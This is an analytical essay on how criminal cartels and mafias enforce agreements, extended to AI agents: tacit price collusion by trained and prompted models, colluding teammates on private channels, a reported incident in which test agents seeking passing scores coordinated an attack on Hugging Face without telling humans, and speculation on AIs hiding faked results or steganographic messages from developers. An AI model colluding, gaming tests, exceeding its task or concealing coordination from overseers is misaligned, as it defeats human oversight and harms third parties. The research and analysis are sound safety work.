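Changes in the drug trade made territory more valuable during the same years. Colombia began seizing more cocaine in 2006, and Castillo, Mejía and Restrepo (discussed by Calderón and colleagues) found that the resulting price rises gave Mexican groups more reason to fight over routes. Dell puts the elasticity of demand for cocaine at about −0.5, so if the price rises by 20%, buyers cut their purchases by only about 10%. Sales revenue then rises by about 8%, and a group that can still get cocaine through gains more from holding a route. This helps explain why violence rose across much of Mexico, but not why homicides rose in particular towns just after a leader was removed there.

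By 2013 many groups also had income from outside the drug trade, including mass kidnappings, extortion and theft from the state oil industry, according to Crisis Group (2013). A gang with its own income loses less by leaving an alliance, so these crimes may have caused some of the fragmentation. A local gang that lives on extortion, for example, does not need a Colombian supplier or a partner at the border. The crimes could also be a result of fragmentation, if cells turned to extortion after losing the leaders who connected them to the drug trade.

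### The Jalisco cartel after El Mencho

On 22 February 2026, Mexican forces killed Nemesio Oseguera Cervantes, known as El Mencho, who led the Jalisco New Generation Cartel. Twenty-five National Guard members died in the operation, and within hours the cartel was burning vehicles and blocking roads across 20 states. A war of succession looked likely. Infobae's *De Grupo Élite a Los Guerreros* (2026) named five possible heirs, all of whom commanded armed wings, alone or jointly.

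By October, however, the cartel had avoided an internal split, according to a US report described in *¿Qué pasó con el CJNG tras la muerte de 'El Mencho'?* (Alcántara Contreras, 2026). It is less clear who led it. The police had captured one of the five, Audias Flores Silva, in April. In July, the US government named El Mencho's stepson, Juan Carlos Valencia González, as the new leader, and TV Azteca's *Así quedó la estructura del CJNG tras la muerte de "El Mencho"* (2026) listed another of the five as his second in command. Dittmar, Bonello and Asmann (2026), in *US Names El Mencho's Successor*, were sceptical because Valencia had stayed almost invisible to the public for nearly two decades. In August, Sánchez (2026) wrote in *A seis meses de la muerte de "El Mencho"* that Valencia now held absolute power.

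García-Ponce had suggested in March that El Mencho's cartel might hold together because it worked like a network of regional franchises. Commanders who already ran their own territories might prefer to keep them rather than fight for the top post. El Mencho's stepson also had a family claim to the leadership. Because government forces had killed El Mencho, his death was not in itself evidence that any of his commanders had broken a promise. In Sinaloa, by contrast, the men who had to renew the alliance included sons from the partner's family, which had kidnapped Zambada.

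Alcántara Contreras reported that there had been no split, but less than eight months had passed by then. The Sinaloa factions went to war within seven weeks of Zambada's kidnapping, while the murder of Rodolfo Carrillo Fuentes took more than three years to lead to full-scale war over Juárez.

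## How authorities turn members against each other

After soldiers arrested Alfredo Beltrán Leyva, his brothers started a war simply because they suspected that an ally had informed on him. Governments can create such suspicion deliberately by offering a lighter punishment to a member who reports the others. This can break up even an agreement the police don't know about, because each member has to worry that another will accept the offer.

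### The race to confess

For price-fixing firms, this offer is called a leniency programme. The first firm to report the cartel and hand over evidence escapes the fine. Firms that confess later may get a smaller reduction, and a firm that stays silent pays the full fine.

Suppose two firms each expect 20 in further profit from their cartel, and each would pay a fine of 100 if convicted (the figures are invented). If both stay silent, there is a 15% chance of conviction, so each expects to gain 20 − 15 = 5. If only one confesses, it gives up the further profit but pays no fine, while the other pays 100. If both confess, each has an even chance of being first, so each expects to pay 50.

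If p is the chance that the partner confesses, silence is the better choice when

5(1 − p) − 100p > −50p,

so p must be below 1/11, or about 9%.

Without the programme, a firm that confessed would pay the full 100, so it would have no reason to confess, no matter how little it trusted its partner. With the programme, a firm that sees a 10% chance that its partner will confess is better off confessing itself. The partner can work this out too, so it has more reason to hurry. Two firms that would both prefer to stay silent can therefore end up racing to report each other.

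An investigation makes a race to confess more likely. If it raises the chance of conviction above 20%, staying silent has a negative expected payoff, even for a firm that trusts its partner completely. Brisset and Peterlé (2025) point out in *Impact of Leniency Programs and Follow-on Damages on Cartel Deterrence* that, in practice, a substantial share of firms apply for leniency only after an investigation has begun.

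### Evidence from the United States and Europe

In 1993, the United States committed to sparing the first firm to confess and made leniency available even after an investigation had started. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, studied the effect using all the cartel charges that American prosecutors brought over 20 years. He could not count hidden cartels, so he looked at how the number of discoveries changed. Discoveries should jump after the reform if leniency helps uncover cartels, then fall if it also discourages firms from forming them, because there are fewer to find.

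Cartel discoveries peaked after the reform and then fell back to about their earlier level, according to *Short and Long Run Effects of Leniency Programs on Cartel Stability* (Borrell, García and colleagues, 2024). Miller concluded that this pattern was consistent with better detection and stronger deterrence. That is reasonable if prosecutors were still catching a larger share of cartels, because finding about the same number as before would then mean that fewer existed. But discoveries could also have fallen because firms had finished confessing to a backlog of old cartels. In their larger American sample, Levenstein and Suslow found that the stronger policy had no significant effect on cartel breakup, though it had some association with fewer new cartels.

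Borrell and colleagues compared 243 cartel cases decided by the European Commission and the Spanish competition authority. The European Union introduced leniency in 1996 and Spain in 2008, so they could compare cases in one jurisdiction with cases in the other. Under leniency, the average duration of discovered cartels roughly doubled in the short run and fell by about 57% in the long run. One explanation is that weak cartels collapsed before anyone found them, so the authorities at first uncovered mostly durable ones, and that firms later formed fewer cartels that could last.

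Part of the long-run fall may be an artifact of the data. The Spanish data end in 2018, so a cartel that formed after Spain introduced leniency could have lasted at most about ten years. Borrell and colleagues also acknowledge they cannot tell whether leniency has made undiscovered cartels more stable.

Firms can also replace a cartel with a merger, which leaves no partner to confess. Žaldokas reports in *The Effects of Global Leniency Programs on Margins and Mergers* that leniency laws passed between 1990 and 2012 reduced firms' profit margins, but that firms responded with more mergers, which hurt the businesses they supplied.

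### Fewer applications and more damages claims

Leniency applications in the mostly rich countries of the OECD fell by 58% between 2015 and 2021, according to the OECD's *The Future of Effective Leniency Programmes* (2023). They then recovered to 383 in 2023, the most since 2016 (OECD, 2025), before falling by 20% in 2024. The OECD's yearly changes, which exclude the United States, combine to put applications in 2024 about 37% below their 2015 level.

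Fewer applications could mean that leniency has worked and fewer cartels remain to report. They could also mean that authorities have relied too much on confessions and stopped looking for cartels themselves, so firms no longer fear discovery. The pandemic probably explains much of the 46% drop in 2020, when investigators could not easily search offices.

Another possible cause is that customers increasingly sue for damages, and leniency usually gives little protection against these suits. The truck maker MAN was the first member of its European cartel to apply for leniency and escaped all fines, but Spanish courts have since ordered it to pay millions of euros in damages.

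In the earlier example, suppose each convicted firm also has to pay its customers 30, including a firm that confesses. Silence is now worth only 0.5 if both firms keep quiet, because a conviction would cost each of them 130. But confessing alone costs 30 instead of nothing, so a firm can tolerate much more doubt about its partner:

| Policy | Value of silence if both firms keep quiet | Silence is better if the chance that the partner confesses is below |
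|---|---|---|
| Fines without leniency | 5 | 100% |
| Fines with leniency | 5 | 9% |
| Leniency, but every firm pays damages of 30 | 0.5 | 38% |
| Leniency, and a public fund pays the first confessor's damages | 0.5 | Less than 1% |

Damages therefore make the cartel less profitable but also make its members less afraid of each other. Protecting the first confessor restores the fear.

Brisset and Peterlé tested how the risk of paying damages affects cartels in an experiment with 118 students, who set prices in pairs and could form a cartel by agreeing to chat. Pairs had a cartel in 26.5% of the first ten rounds with fines alone, and in 48% when both firms also risked damages. The figure was 59% when the partner had to pay the reporting firm's share of the damages, and 35% when a public fund paid that share. Over the first 20 rounds, cartel members reported in 30% of their decisions on whether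 to report with fines alone, but in only 11% when both firms risked damages.

The higher number of cartels surprised the researchers, whose model had predicted the opposite. They suggest that free conversation built trust, and that damages strengthened it by making betrayal less attractive. The reporting rates are less certain, because the differences were statistically significant only in regressions, not in a simple comparison of pairs. Bodnar, Fremerey and colleagues instead found that damages reduced cartel formation, though the cartels that did form were more stable. Both effects were weaker when participants could chat freely, as real conspirators can.

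Data on actual leniency applications don't settle the question either. Competition Policy International (2022) reports that applications fell faster in several places that had recently introduced private claims, but also fell sharply in the United States, where such claims are much older.

### Reporting as a punishment for cheating

Leniency can also help a cartel discipline its members. Without it, a firm that reports a partner for secretly cutting prices pays the fine too, so a threat to report is hard to believe. With leniency, reporting costs the firm only its future cartel profits, which the cheating may already have ruined. But the cheating firm can protect itself by reporting the cartel on the same day it cuts its price, so leniency strengthens the cartel only if the firms it cheated expect to report first.

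*Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust* (Spagnolo, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2009) reports a laboratory experiment on cartels. Fines without leniency led to fewer cartels but higher cartel prices, because participants reported those who cheated even though they had to pay a fine themselves. Adding leniency reduced the number of cartels further but made the remaining ones more stable. When participants could earn a reward for reporting, they reported systematically and prices finally fell.

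Fear of betrayal seems to be the main reason leniency deters cartels. *Trust, Leniency and Deterrence* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2014) found that a high fine combined with leniency strongly deterred cartels even when the authority had no chance of finding them on its own. The earlier example shows why. If there is no chance of conviction without a confession, silence is the better choice until the chance that the partner confesses passes 29%. Raising the fine from 100 to 400 brings that threshold back down to 9%.

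The United States now also pays outside informants. The law firm A&O Shearman reports in *Strengthening investigative powers signifies a continued appetite for enforcement* that the Justice Department made its first award, $1 million, in January 2026, in a case about rigged bids on an online used-car auction site. The report mentions an argument that such rewards may encourage leniency applications, because a company has to worry about its employees as well as its partners. In the example, if five employees know about the cartel and each independently has a 1% chance of exposing it, even a company that trusts its partner completely is better off confessing first.

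### The Palermo trial and Italian law on collaborators

Mafia prosecutors faced a harder problem, since witnesses risked being killed. *Accomplice-Witness and Organized Crime* (Acconcia, Immordino and colleagues, 2013) describes a trial of 114 Sicilian mafiosi in the late 1960s that ended in only ten convictions. In a trial that began in 1969, the court acquitted all 64 defendants after mafiosi tampered with the evidence. In 1982, Italy made it a crime simply to belong to a mafia, but prosecutors still needed people who could describe the organization from inside.

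Tommaso Buscetta and another mafioso, Salvatore Contorno, supplied most of the crucial evidence for the mass trial of 474 defendants that opened in Palermo in 1986. Buscetta's description of the Palermo commission let the prosecution argue that its leaders were responsible for crimes other members committed for Cosa Nostra. In December 1987, the court convicted 360 people, sentencing 19 to life and the others to a total of 2,665 years in prison.

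The two men talked before Italy had a law rewarding mafia collaborators. They belonged to the losing side of the Mafia war, so the organization they betrayed was already trying to destroy them and their allies. In 1991, parliament gave other members a reason to cooperate by raising sentences for mafia crimes, reducing them for members who gave useful information, and setting up a protection programme. More than a thousand mafiosi had agreed to cooperate by 2013, though few did so before they were under investigation.

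Italy's 41-bis prison regime, imposed on mafia bosses in 1992, sharply limits visits, letters and contact with other prisoners. It is meant to stop bosses from giving orders, but it also makes a long sentence harder to bear.

Suppose a mafioso faces 20 years in prison, or five if he testifies. Testifying saves him 15 years. He sees a 15% chance of a reprisal that would be as bad for him as 80 years in prison, which gives an expected cost of 12 years. He would also lose money that the clan pays his family, worth another five to him. The total cost is 17, so he stays silent. The state can change his decision in two ways:

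- If harsh conditions make each year 50% worse, silence costs him the equivalent of 30 ordinary years, and testifying saves him 25.
- If protection cuts the chance of a reprisal to 10%, testifying costs him 13 instead of 17.

But if he thinks he has a 50% chance of acquittal, staying silent means only ten years in prison on average under ordinary conditions. Testifying would then shorten his expected sentence by only five years, so even good protection would not persuade him. Consistent with this, Acconcia and colleagues found that in the ten judicial districts most affected by mafias, fewer members became collaborators between 2000 and 2007 where and when courts acquitted more mafia defendants. They accounted for lasting differences between districts, but collaborators' evidence can lead to more convictions, so collaboration may explain part of the link by reducing acquittals.

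### The American Commission trial

The American racketeering law of 1970, known as RICO, let prosecutors charge people with running a criminal organization through a pattern of crimes, instead of trying each crime separately. In the Commission trial of 1986, federal prosecutors in New York treated the Mafia's Commission as such an organization. The jury convicted eight men. The judge sentenced three of them, whom prosecutors identified as bosses of New York families, to 100 years each.

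Investigators had hidden microphones where the bosses talked, including in a car used by Antonio Corallo of the Lucchese family, so the case depended less on betrayal than the Palermo trial did. But the long sentences gave other members a strong reason to testify. Salvatore Gravano, John Gotti's underboss, admitted taking part in 19 murders but received only a five-year sentence in return for helping to convict Gotti, who got life.

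### How the mafias responded

Mafias tried to make testifying more dangerous. In November 1993, Sicilian mafiosi kidnapped Giuseppe Di Matteo, the 12-year-old son of a man who had told prosecutors about Falcone's murder. They held him for more than two years to make his father retract his evidence, then strangled him. The father kept cooperating, but other mafiosi could see what might happen to their own children if they testified.

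Clans also reward silence by paying prisoners' legal fees and supporting their families. This is expensive when many members are in prison. A clan that pays 100 families €1,500 a month each (an invented figure) spends €1.8 million a year. The arrests also leave it with fewer men to earn that money. If it stops paying, its prisoners have less to lose by talking.

Bosses can also limit what each member knows. In a group of 100 in which everyone knows everyone's crimes, and each member independently has a 1% chance of testifying, the chance that someone will expose a given member is about 63%. If only four others know what he has done, the chance is about 4%. After the arrests of the early 1990s, Cosa Nostra became more secretive about who its new members were. But members who don't know each other find it harder to settle disputes or to check whether someone is cheating.

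### How far testimony weakened the mafias

Police recorded 719 mafia murders in Italy in 1991 and 119 in 2007, a fall of 83%. Robberies and kidnappings unrelated to the mafias did not fall in the same way. Acconcia and colleagues see this as evidence that the 1991 law deterred mafia crime. They note that murders rose and fell similarly in four provinces with different mafias, so the end of a single mafia war is unlikely to explain the fall.

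Reggio Calabria, one of those provinces, fits their argument poorly. Murders fell there too, even though the 'Ndrangheta produced few collaborators, and its clans had ended a major war and created their own council in 1991. The government also introduced the harsh prison regime and sent soldiers to Sicily within about a year of the law. A mafia may also kill less because it has learned to avoid attention rather than because it is weak.

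Prosecutions provide more direct evidence of what collaborators contributed. Acconcia and colleagues compared the number of prosecutions with the number of crimes police reported, since prosecutors, not police, handle collaborators' information. For mafia membership, this ratio jumped in 1992 and later reached about 2, while for ordinary criminal associations it stayed around 1. But local figures begin only in 1993, so they cannot show whether the rise started with the law. Italy may also have moved more prosecutors to mafia cases at the same time.

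Rewarding testimony also rewards lies, so more prosecutions do not always put more guilty people in prison. In 1985, an Italian court sentenced the television presenter Enzo Tortora to ten years in prison after Camorra members falsely accused him of drug trafficking. An appeal court cleared him a year later.

Leniency may also make it easier for a mafia to recruit, according to a model by Acconcia and colleagues. A recruit who knows he can later trade information for a lighter sentence takes less risk by joining, so a boss can pay him less. They argue that a well-designed programme still reduces crime overall, because the boss is more likely to be convicted.

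Two of the bosses who met in 2018 to rebuild Cosa Nostra's commission became witnesses, so the failure to rebuild it is stronger evidence of lasting damage than the fall in murders. But Totò Riina and Bernardo Provenzano died in prison without cooperating.

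## What AI agents have done when they could collude

Some firms are starting to let AI agents (AI models that take actions through tools over many steps) set prices, bid and trade for them. Two such agents could keep prices high without any agreement between people. The firms would then have no cartel to confess to, and competition law, which targets agreements, may not reach such tacit collusion.

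### High prices without a cartel

Suppose two shops buy an item for $1 and sell it for $2, when competition would bring the price down to about $1.50. If each shop would match a price cut the next day, neither can gain much by cutting. Now suppose instead that both owners simply double what they paid and never look at each other's prices. Either shop could undercut the other and keep the customers it won. Both pairs charge the same price, but only the first is a cartel, because its members would punish a price cut.

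Past prices may not be enough to tell whether a firm lowered its price to punish a rival for cutting first. A firm that cares only about today's profit will also lower its price after a rival's cut, because the cut lowers its own most profitable price. In a pricing game that economists often use to study collusion, such a firm lowers its price by 29 to 44 cents when a rival cuts by one dollar.

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested directly for punishment. They copied a running simulated market, including the agents' records of past play and the upcoming random numbers, and forced one agent in the copy to cut its price for a single period. For example, if both agents charge 1.81 and one is forced to cut to 1.63, the rival has matched the cut in full if it charges 1.63 in the next period of the copy but 1.81 in the original. Tran and Yu classified the rival's response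 as enforcement if it was stronger than that of a firm that cares only about current profit and the cut was unprofitable for the agent that made it.

The researchers first checked that the test detects agents known to punish price cuts. They told one language model to respond to any cut by charging the competitive price for a period. It lowered its price by 1.72 times the cheater's cut, and the cheater lost money. The test could still miss a firm that ignores a single cut and punishes only repeated cheating.

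### What training taught the pricing agents

In 2020, the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues reported that simple programs called Q-learners could learn to collude in this pricing game. A Q-learner tries every price many times and keeps a table of how much profit each one has earned after each set of recent prices. Other economists have argued that the high prices came from quirks in how the programs learn rather than from collusion. Tran and Yu tested Q-learners in the same game. When one cheated by cutting its price, its rival cut its own price by 1.3 times as much, and the cheat lost money. This supports Calvano's view that the programs had learned to collude.

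The same kind of program, a Q-learner, behaved very differently in a simulated financial market. Q-learners there traded cautiously enough to come 86% of the way from the competitive outcome to the cartel outcome. But when one traded more aggressively, its rival never reacted, and the deviation was profitable. Random noise had made aggressive orders look bad during training, so the programs had stopped trying them.

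Tran and Yu then trained small language models by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat choices that earned a high reward. Before training, their main model priced so far above the monopoly level that it earned about an eighth of the competitive profit. What it learned depended on the rival it trained against. The table shows what happened when they paired the trained model with a copy of itself, using the first run of each kind:

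| Rival in training | Price against its own copy | Copy's response to a 10% cut | Effect of undercutting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | About the competitive price | None | No clear gain or loss |
| A rival that copied its last price | Twice its cost | None | Gains 39% of one period's competitive profit |
| A rival that undercut it | Twice its cost | Matches it in full | Loses 18% of one period's competitive profit |

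The agents in the last two rows charged the same price and earned about one and a half times the competitive profit. The agent in the second row kept its price high because it had learned that its rival would respond to a price cut by cutting too. It had never met a rival that cut first, and had not learned to respond to one. Two such agents both keep their prices high, although either could profit by cutting its price.

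The agent in the last row had trained against a rival that undercut the monopoly price by 10% to 25% in about half of the periods. It learned to match these cuts, so two copies of it could hold each other to a high price. This happened in only 4 of 9 training runs, and only narrowly in two of those. With so few runs, the true share could be anywhere from 14% to 79%. In two other runs, the copies undercut each other in a price war.

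Even the successful pairs enforced their price weakly. A price of twice cost is slightly above the monopoly price, so a small cut that the rival matches brings both firms closer to the most profitable price. Cuts of up to 5% therefore raised the cutting firm's profit, while cuts of 20% reduced it.

A costly price war, the punishment in Green and Porter's model, would have deterred the undercutting rival and earned the agent more. No language model discovered this unaided, because in each of the nine runs the model tried a price war only 5 to 23 times in roughly 40,000 responses to cheating, too rarely to learn that it earned more. When Tran and Yu forced a price war into one response in ten, the model learned to start them itself in all four runs, but in three of those runs it did so mostly in situations like the ones where it had been forced to. Q-learners found the price war in 49 of 50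 runs, though they needed 30 times as much experience.

The trained models were very small by current standards, with between 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and they trained for a few hundred rounds at most. Larger models with longer training might find punishments that these did not. But Tran and Yu found that untrained models of up to 32 billion parameters tried the price war no more often.

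### Models that had only instructions

Most firms would probably give instructions to a ready-made model rather than train their own. Of the nine ready-made models that Tran and Yu tested in the pricing game, only OpenAI's GPT-5.2 punished price cuts. It matched a 10% cut in full, while a firm that cared only about current profit would have matched about 37% of it. Yet its prices reached a cartel-like level in two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not clearly above the competitive level.

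Several of the other models charged high prices for reasons unrelated to their rivals. If every amount in the game is multiplied by ten, as if the currency had changed, a real cartel's percentage markup should stay the same. The markup changed in six of seven cases, so those models were probably reacting to the size of the numbers in their instructions.

These results weaken some earlier evidence that language models punish rivals for cutting prices. Fish and colleagues had reported that language models price above the competitive level. They inferred punishment partly from the link between a firm's price and its rival's previous price, and partly from what the models wrote. Tran and Yu found the same kind of link in a model instructed to count only the current period, which therefore had no future profits to protect by punishing. Other models wrote about price wars or retaliation in up to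 16% of their responses but never retaliated when a rival cut its price. However, Tran and Yu did not test GPT-4, which Fish and colleagues had used, so they have not shown that those agents failed to punish. They tested the newer GPT-5.5 only in the financial market, where it traded at about the competitive level.

### Published rules and fines

In another experiment, *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tried to stop agents from dividing up a market. Two firms run by language models chose how much of two products to make in each round. The firms could not message each other, but they could see past prices, output and profits. In an earlier version of the game, firms had often ended up each specialising in a different product, which leaves both with little competition.

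The researchers ran the game 90 times under each of three policies, using three models in six pairings. Under the first, the firms had no rules. Under the second, their instructions included a written ban on collusion. Under the third, a separate program monitored the production figures and applied a published list of penalties. The program first issued a warning, then took 35%, 75% or 100% of a firm's profit for the round, and as a last resort suspended the firm from the market. Firms that returned to competing could earn relief from their fines.

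| Policy | Average collusion score (0 to 4) | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 3.1 | 50% |
| Written ban | 3.0 | 44% |
| Published penalties | 1.8 | 6% |

The written ban made little difference overall, and one model, GPT-5 Mini, scored worse with it. The penalties reduced the score for all six pairings.

But the threat alone did not make the firms obey. The program acted in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings and 427 fines. It monitored specialisation and market concentration, the two measures that make up the collusion score, so a firm could have avoided fines by making a little more of its second product without competing much harder. Total profits fell by 16%, which suggests more competition, though the fines caused some of the fall.

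Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues studied third-party enforcement against collusion. They measured how the firms divided the market and never forced one of them to cheat, so their results don't show whether the firms would have punished each other for breaking a tacit agreement.

### A private channel between teammates

Agents can also collude inside a team that is supposed to share one goal. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on jobs such as transferring hospital patients, assigning software tasks and scheduling meetings. They gave two agents on each team a private channel but did not tell them to collude. They measured whether the pair came closer to their best possible results than their teammates did to theirs. Another model scored the messages for signs of collusion.

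With the private channel, the pair's advantage over the others rose for 11 of the 19 models, but the pair's messages looked clearly more collusive for only two. When the researchers told the pair to maximise their joint reward, both counts rose to 15 models.

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that most models tend to collude when given a private channel, but a count of 11 out of 19 is weak support for this. If the channel had no effect and each model's result were equally likely to go up or down, 11 or more would go up about a third of the time. Fifteen or more would go up only about 1% of the time, so the effect of telling the pair to favour themselves is much clearer. The private channel also gave the pair more room to communicate, which could have helped them even if they didn't want to disadvantage anyone. In one message, an agent claimed a poster-making task that suited it and suggested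 avoiding duplicate work, as a good teammate would.

Agents that planned to collude often failed to act on the plan, a pattern the researchers call "collusion on paper". Colluding agents that claimed authority or offered favours to influence their teammates sometimes all chose the same attractive task and ended up worse off. Colluding pairs did better if one member controlled resources everyone needed. Checking agents' claims and auditing the private channel both reduced collusion.

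### How agents decide whom to trust

For an agreement to last, partners must also notice who is reliable. Chen (2026) studied this in *Trust Between AI Agents* with a game in which four agents must escape from a room. Each knows one part of a four-part password and can pay a coin to check a teammate's part. An agent that volunteers a wrong password dies, and if nobody volunteers, the game eliminates one agent at random.

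Three of the four agents ran on the model being tested, and a script controlled the fourth. Chen measured trust by how much less a model checked its teammates when it remembered earlier games. When the scripted agent was always right, four of the six models cut their checking by roughly 60% to 85%. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, went from 4.9 checks a game to 1.3. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed, going from 6.2 to 5.7, and nearly all of its deaths came from the penalty for not volunteering.

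When the fourth agent made a mistake, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed more of their checks at that agent, while the two Claude models rechecked the whole team. Two mistakes in a row had a larger effect than two far apart. Claude Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57% of its checks at the unreliable agent after consecutive mistakes, compared with 24% when the mistakes were spread out.

So some models can track a partner's record and act on it. But the scripted agent gained nothing by being wrong, and the other agents could only check it more often; they had no way to punish it. Chen also ran each version with memory only five or ten times per model, so the smaller differences between models may not hold up in more runs.

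### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest known case of cooperation between AI agents was an accident. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills. The agents were supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found and used a shared message board. Between 8 and 13 July they posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

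In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, report that many of the agents had tasks that turned out to be impossible. These agents still sought a passing score, and most of those that joined the attack were trying to find out how OpenAI would score the test. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

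The agents divided up the work without a human telling them to. The agent that started the board gave its notes to another agent with the same task and a larger budget. This successor sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of those on the board while it was active. Agents that received them often passed parts of the work to others. The investigators picked 30 agents at random, and nine of them had received work that originated with this coordinator. During the attack, other agents took over as coordinators and assigned each participant to a "lane".

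The agents also developed rules for sharing resources. A job could have an "owner", and an agent could post HOLD to ask others to wait or VETO to block a plan. In one case, a shared file disappeared while its owner was not responding. Another agent had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could replace the file. It checked how an earlier case had gone, announced a countdown and replaced the file when nobody objected, and the owner later thanked it.

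After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically. At least 19 agents published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages. A signature showed that two messages came from the same agent, but not that the agent was trustworthy. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

Some agents risked their own tasks to get information for the rest. Coordinators appointed recruiters to find volunteers, who were often near the end of their budgets. One agent promised to run a risky experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another urged it to keep its word, arguing that its score was already lost and that the result would help hundreds of others. The first agent apparently went ahead.

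The agents that volunteered for these sacrifices often had little to lose. Many believed they would fail the test whatever they did, and one reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." An agent with more to lose could decide differently. One proposed a series of experiments but dropped its own just before finishing, because it thought the risk to its task outweighed the benefit.

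The agents largely had the same goal, and one agent's success did not lower another's score. A method that worked for one could help them all, so an agent usually lost little by sharing it. But the drug sellers in the first section could each gain by taking the other's customers. The incident therefore shows that AI agents can coordinate on a large scale, but it is weak evidence about whether rivals could stop each other from cheating.

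The agents sometimes got in each other's way. Many ignored requests to hold. One announced a risky plan, allowed only about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when none arrived. Another discovered that someone had overwritten its work despite its HOLD. It considered whether the culprit was reckless or malicious, but it planned to reverse the change and post a veto, and didn't mention a penalty.

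The investigators had too many transcripts to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They warn that its summaries may have made the agents look more coordinated than they were. Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

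Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. At least one agent refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another asked the board whether it could email a real researcher to request access to a dataset. A second agent vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), and the first did not send the email. Between three and six agents considered telling a human what was happening, but none did.

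## Where the comparison with AI systems holds and where it fails

Suppose two AI systems agreed to hide from the people who run them that both had faked their test results. Neither could ask a court to enforce the deal. As Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) point out in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, the law does not generally treat an AI agent as a legal person that must answer for a breach of contract, and no court would uphold an agreement to deceive people anyway. The two systems would also have to hide the deal from their developers, who can usually read their messages and the records of their actions. In this respect they would be closer to prisoners than to mafiosi, because the people they were hiding from would control nearly everything around them.

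AI systems that could not enforce agreements in court would face the same commitment problem as criminals, and would need some way to make betrayal worse for the betrayer than keeping the agreement. But Ciliberto and colleagues argue that giving an AI agent legal duties would not by itself give it a reason to care about breaking them. A threat from another AI system might not give it a reason either. A drug dealer wants to stay alive and out of prison, but it is uncertain whether an AI system wants anything beyond finishing its current task, and much of the comparison depends on whether it does.

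### Copies instead of relatives

Other copies of the same model are the closest thing an AI system has to a family. A father learns how his son will behave by watching him grow up, while a model might predict a copy's behavior fairly well just by working out what it would do itself.

Copies do not necessarily want the same thing, though. Two copies told to maximise the profits of competing shops are rivals, but their similarity might still help them cooperate. Suppose the two drug sellers from the first section will deal only once. Each earns 50 if both keep their prices up and 30 if both undercut. If only one undercuts, he earns 80 and the other earns 10. Let p be the chance that the other seller makes the same choice. A seller who keeps his price up can then expect to earn 50p + 10(1 − p), and one who undercuts can expect to earn 30p + 80(1 − p). Keeping the price up looks better when p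 is above about 78%.

Two people are rarely that alike, but two copies of a model may be. Philosophers disagree about whether such similarity is a good reason to cooperate, since neither seller's choice causes the other's. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) says that most of the literature on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about choosing when someone has predicted your choice, is about this question.

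Copies are also easy to infiltrate. A developer can run another copy, place it among the others, and instruct it to report what it learns. Joseph Pistone pretended to be a jewel thief for almost five years to infiltrate the Mafia, but this informer would not have to pretend to be the same model as its partners. Copies also don't always act alike, because their instructions and recent experience differ. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, at least one agent refused to take part while hundreds of others went ahead.

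### Threats and shared guilt

An AI system has no body to injure or relatives to kidnap, but another system could still delete its files, spoil its results or stop cooperating with it. These threats are mostly weaker than a mafia's, so a deal that rests on them requires the parties to give more weight to future payoffs (a higher discount factor).

Shared guilt may not hold AI systems to an agreement either, because it works only on a partner that has a reason to avoid exposure. If a model's goals extend only to its current task, and developers would retrain or withdraw it long afterwards, the threat of exposure gives it almost no reason to comply. A model with long-term goals would have more reason to comply, because retraining could change those goals.

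A copy of a model that reports another copy for colluding also gives the developer evidence about itself, because both are the same model. The developer will probably retrain or withdraw the whole model, so the informer can't expect the leniency that Salvatore Gravano received. The developer could promise to keep the model in service, but would then be knowingly running a model that was willing to collude. This makes it harder to turn copies against each other than to turn rival firms, though a copy that disapproved of the plan might still report it without a reward.

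### Reputation and short lives

A bad reputation is little use against a partner who can change his name. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that reputation systems for AI agents depend on lasting identities for this reason. Changing identity is even easier for an agent than for a Telegram merchant with 100 usernames. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, imagine a penalised "Model A" that returns as "Model A.1" after its developer changes it by 1%. An agent may also start each session with no memory of earlier partners unless someone has saved notes for it.

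A model could have a reputation even if its individual copies don't. An agent might trust any copy of a model that usually keeps its promises, just as a drug seller in a California prison needs to know only which gang the buyer belongs to. But the gang's leader can punish a member who doesn't pay, and copies of a model normally have no such leader.

Whether cooperation is worthwhile depends on how many more times the parties expect to deal with each other, so it can be worthwhile for AI agents even though developers often replace models within months. If two agents deal once a minute and expect to run for another week on average, they have about 10,000 dealings ahead of them. The chance that any given dealing is the last is about 0.01%, so the discount factor is about 0.9999. A short life is therefore a weak obstacle to price fixing. A known end date is a greater one, because an agent with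 a fixed number of steps can tell in advance which round will be the last.

The fact that AI models are soon replaced matters more for a plan that would take years. The models that made the agreement would have to rely on their successors to keep it, and Mexican trafficking alliances often broke down when new leaders inherited them. An AI system could influence its successor only if people let it take part in the training.

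### Promises built into software

AI systems might also have some advantages over criminals. Idowu and colleagues cite research showing that language models can hide secrets in ordinary-looking text without an overseer noticing. AI systems might also be able to make promises they cannot break.

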